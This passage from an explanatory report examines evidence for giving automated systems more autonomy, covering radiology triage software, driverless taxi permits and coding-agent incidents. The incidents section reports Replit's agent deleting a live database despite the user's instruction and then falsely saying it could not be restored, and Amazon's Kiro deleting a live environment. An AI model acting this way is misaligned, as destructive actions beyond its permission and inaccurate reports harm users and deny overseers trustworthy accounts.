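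A Danish study gives some idea of the software's reliability. Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested it on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at four hospitals, and specialist chest radiologists decided which images were abnormal. The software flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images (99.1%) and correctly cleared 120 normal ones, about 8% of all images.

The software alone would have cleared 130 X-rays, 120 normal ones and 10 abnormal ones it missed. About 1 in 13 of its unattended reports would therefore have been wrong, which makes the 99.1% less reassuring. The researchers classed the abnormality as critical in only one of the ten. The hospitals' radiologists had mentioned abnormalities in just 72% of the abnormal images, partly because a clinical report may leave out findings that don't matter for the patient's care.

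The comparison shows that agreement with the usual reviewer would have been a poor test here. If Plesner and colleagues had taken the hospitals' reports as the truth, they would have counted many of the software's correct warnings as false alarms. But they tested saved images, so the study can't show how patients would fare once a hospital stopped having radiologists read the images the software cleared.

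### From safety drivers to driverless taxis

A self-driving car with a safety driver doesn't wait for approval, so removing the driver is a move from monitored to unattended action. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public around Phoenix in 2020, after years of driving with people at the wheel. It based the decision on several kinds of evidence, including simulated crashes, tests on closed courses and the analysis described earlier of what its cars would have done if the safety driver hadn't taken over.

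California issues separate permits for testing self-driving vehicles with a driver, testing them without one, and offering a service to the public. For driverless tests, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires a communication link to a trained remote operator, a plan for dealing with police and firefighters, and proof that the company can pay $5 million in damages. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. In 2025 the DMV proposed a minimum test distance before each move to the next stage, such as 50,000 miles for an ordinary car. That could expose common faults, but fatal crashes are too rare for 50,000 miles of testing to show how often they would happen.

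#### What takeover counts missed

Companies that test self-driving cars with safety drivers in California have had to report how often the driver takes over. In the 2022 reports, General Motors' subsidiary Cruise drove about 96,000 miles per takeover, compared with about 17,000 for Waymo. A promotion rule based on takeovers would have ranked Cruise well ahead. In August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

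Two months later, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

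A takeover count could hardly have revealed this fault, because a safety driver would almost certainly have taken control straight after a collision, before the car could show what it would do next. The counts were also hard to compare, because the companies drove on different roads and decided for themselves which takeovers were necessary for safety.

Cruise stopped all its driverless operations and went back to supervised driving in 2024. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December.

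Waymo's later record is much better. A study led by its own researchers covered 56.7 million driverless miles and estimated 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads. But by late 2025, the Austin school district had counted 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. Waymo issued a software recall but didn't bring back safety drivers. The good overall crash rate had not shown how the cars would handle stopped school buses.

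### Incidents after which people tightened control

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services let the company's coding agent, Kiro, fix a problem in a live system. The agent decided to delete and recreate the system's environment, according to a *Financial Times* report two months later. A service that customers use to track their spending was down in one region for 13 hours. Such changes normally needed a second person's approval, but the agent was working with an engineer's permissions and did not need that approval.

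Amazon disputed that AI was to blame. It called the cause a user error, because the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and pointed out that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Afterwards the company made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

In another well-known case, in July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. The agent deleted the live database, including records of more than 1,000 executives, even though Lemkin had told it not to change anything. It also told him, wrongly, that the data could not be restored. Replit responded mainly with technical limits. It separated test databases from live ones, improved recovery, and promised a planning mode in which the agent could not change the code.

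One agent could delete live systems because it inherited an engineer's permissions, and the other could because test and live data weren't separate. Neither was given this access because of a record of good work. These incidents are therefore poor evidence about whether a careful promotion rule works, but strong evidence that an organisation should check what an agent can do before relying on an approval gate. They also don't show that Amazon's new reviewers will catch the next mistake, whereas Replit's separation of databases doesn't depend on anyone noticing a mistake.

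### Cases with too little evidence

Companies' success stories often leave out the figures needed to judge whether an agent should get more autonomy. Vorwerck, writing for Anthropic, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who left an agent working from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. and found three code changes waiting in the morning. This shows the agent can work for seven hours, but not that its changes were correct. At Gusto, the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions, but the article doesn't say how many blocks were justified or what the classifier missed. Anthropic also chose which customers to feature.

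The stories are more useful as a record of what people still refuse to delegate. Engineers at Nuro and the health technology company Garner Health keep control of messages to other people, and Nuro's engineers forbid the most dangerous deletions outright. These limits depend on who a mistake would affect and whether anyone could undo it, and nobody appears to have based them on measured error rates.

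Utah's newer medical pilots can't yet serve as evidence either. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the state's programme also included the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems had signed on. The expansion shows that the idea appeals to companies and hospitals, but not that any of these AI systems is safe without a physician's approval.
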